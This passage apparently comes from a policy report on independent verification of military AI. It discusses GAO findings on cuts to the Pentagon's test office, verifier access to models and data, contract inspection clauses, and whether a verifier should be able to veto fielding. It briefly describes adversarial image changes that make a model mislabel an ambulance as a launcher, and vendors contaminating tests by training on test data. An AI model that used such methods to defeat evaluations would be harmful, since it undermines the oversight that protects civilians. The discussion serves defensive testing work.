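| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
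| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on the office's size before the order. The table's rows for May 2025 add up to 89, but Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites another page of the same GAO report that gives 126 authorised posts. Breaking Defense says 106 of those were filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the count, the order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilians.

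The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. Even so, the staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they each had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. They were particularly short of expertise in electronic warfare, which they would need to judge whether jamming could stop an operator from steering a drone's missile away from a bus.

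The office also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order ended its contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that manages the data. A shortage of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs.

GAO does credit the changes with streamlining some processes. Its findings suggest a greater risk of hidden faults, but they include no confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with a fault that the old office would have caught. In a letter, Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon had still not justified the cuts as of May 2026. The letter is a political document from an opponent of the policy, but most of its figures come from GAO.

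The evidence about AI programs is indirect because GAO did not report on them separately. But according to IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies*, the institute's work for the test office includes methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so the break in support may have slowed work that was already behind. The gap in oversight of fast-track programs is probably more serious. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programs that use a shortened acquisition route, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires, and an urgent military AI project would be a likely candidate for it.

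Outsiders have also lost their best source of information about the office's work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That danger is real when reports describe uncorrected faults in detail, but it doesn't explain why the office could not publish a shorter version that states, for example, whether anyone independent had tested a targeting tool.

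### Getting access to the model

A verifier with a good budget and complete independence may still be unable to examine the system, because the developer controls what she can see.

With the weakest kind of access, she sends pictures to the model and reads the labels that come back. That is enough to repeat the ambulance test. But if the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can save her 300 recordings and train the next version on them, which would make her test worthless. According to GAO, White House budget guidance directs federal agencies to keep vendors from accessing their test data and to make that data as similar as possible to what the system will encounter in use. Whether or not the guidance binds it, a military program can keep its test data from the vendor by running the model on government computers.

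If she also has the weights (the model's parameters), she can search for weaknesses much more efficiently. A program can use them to calculate which small change to a picture of an ambulance would make the model more likely to label it "launcher". Vendors are reluctant to hand over weights because anyone who has them has a copy of the product. One compromise is to let her run her own tools on a locked computer from which nobody can remove the model.

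An independent tester needs the training data to look for duplicates of her test pictures or for tampering. If a vendor will not release the data, it could run the searches for her and report only the number of matches. She would then be relying on the vendor's honesty, so she should include in the searches some files that she knows are in the data. If the vendor reports no match for those, she can't trust the rest of the results.

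Secrecy also keeps information from developers. The developer of a commercial language model may not have clearance to learn that a unit uses the model to rank targets, so its engineers cannot list the hazards of that use. The verifier may know about the targets but not the training data. Neither side can do a complete analysis unless someone has both clearance for the mission and access to the model.

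### Writing the right to inspect into the contract

The government usually has to write access into a contract before signing it. GAO describes a civilian example in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. FEMA officials then found that they could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award.

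Maven had a similar problem. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible, so it could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered each week. The program later added performance requirements and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. The small test contracts are worth copying, because a vendor is most likely to open its model to inspection while it is still competing for the money.

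In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, under an authority that exempts it from the normal federal purchasing rules. GAO warns that such agreements can reduce transparency. Their flexibility could also help a verifier, since both sides are free to write in whatever inspection rights they can agree on. For the recognition aid, a clause might read:

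"The supplier shall deliver each version, with its training-data record, to the government's verifier at least 20 working days before release. The verifier may run any test on government computers and need not disclose the test data. No version may enter use until its fingerprint matches the one in the verifier's report."

The supplier would want something in return, such as a ban on sharing the model with its competitors, and that is a reasonable request. The Pentagon's developmental test office says it is working with contractors on ways to streamline testing while protecting their intellectual property. Department of Defense officials also want "independent" evidence gathered at the most useful points in development.

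### Independence against expertise

The people who understand a learned component best usually work for the company that built it. An outside verifier may ask naive questions, miss an important detail or take months to learn what an insider already knows. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further verifiers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. It also said that independent teams had found errors that others would have overlooked, and that the mere presence of a capable team encouraged developers to do better work.

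Working too closely together is also a risk, because verifiers who attend the same meetings and use the same checklists as the developers may approve a bad group decision without noticing. For the aid, one way to get most of both benefits is to have the developers explain everything but leave the decisions to the verifier. They could brief her on how the monitor works, but she would choose the ambulances, keep the recordings and write the report.

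### Too few verifiers, and too little time

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about buying AI said it was hard to get access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The test office has about four programs on its list for each civilian post, compared with two or three before the cuts, and some of those posts are administrative. If Coons-Reed covered all 378 AI uses that the Pentagon has reported, there would be another eight AI uses for each post.

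Even a much larger office could not examine all of them as thoroughly as the ambulance hazard. The National Academies describe a "focused" form of verification, in which the team studies only the most critical functions in depth. For the drone, the team would study the labels and the link to the missile, and the program's own testers would check the battery display. DefenseScoop reports that Khlaaf, a strong critic of the Pentagon's AI contracts, accepts that some experimental and research projects may not need testing or a risk assessment.

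The complaint that verification causes delay is fair when verifiers join at the end of development. If they find the flaw in the brightness monitor a week before fielding, the developers have to redesign the monitor while the crews wait. In its December 2025 review of test policy, GAO recommended that testers contribute to a program's acquisition strategy and test in repeated rounds. Senator Warren's office says the Pentagon had not carried out any of the review's 13 recommendations by August 2026. A verifier who had read the monitor's design a year earlier could have asked how it handles flashing lights, and answering would have taken an afternoon. She must avoid becoming one of the designers, which she can do by raising problems and leaving the solutions to the developers.

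### Should a verifier be able to block fielding?

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has influence but no general veto. A major program normally cannot go into full production until the Director has reported on its tests, but the law lets it proceed after a bad report. This arrangement suits aircraft better than software. A factory needs years to build 100 aircraft, so there is time for a bad report to have some effect, but a unit can copy a targeting program to 100 computers in a day.

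The argument for a veto is that advice is easy to ignore. An official who has promised a new system by the summer can read that the ambulance risk is High, accept it and proceed. If the report is secret, nobody outside will know. The Pentagon has also shown that it can shrink an office that can only report.

A verifier with a veto can also be wrong, and delaying a system can cost lives. The verifier is more likely to be blamed if an approved system destroys an ambulance than if people die because of a delay, and so has a reason to be too cautious. Commanders are responsible for weighing these risks, and a veto would take that decision away from them.

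Letting the verifier block a single function when a hazard is Catastrophic and its remedy has failed a test seems better than either extreme. The aid's labels would stay off at dusk, but crews could still use them by day. At 20 passes an evening, repeating the dusk trial would take 15 evenings, a short time to go without one function.

A senior official outside the program could overrule the verifier, but only in writing, under his own name and with her report attached. The permission should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that he has to look at the evidence again if the program has not fixed the problem. Congress should receive a copy, classified if necessary. A commander with an urgent need could still get the labels within hours, but a lack of response to the verifier's report would not count as permission.
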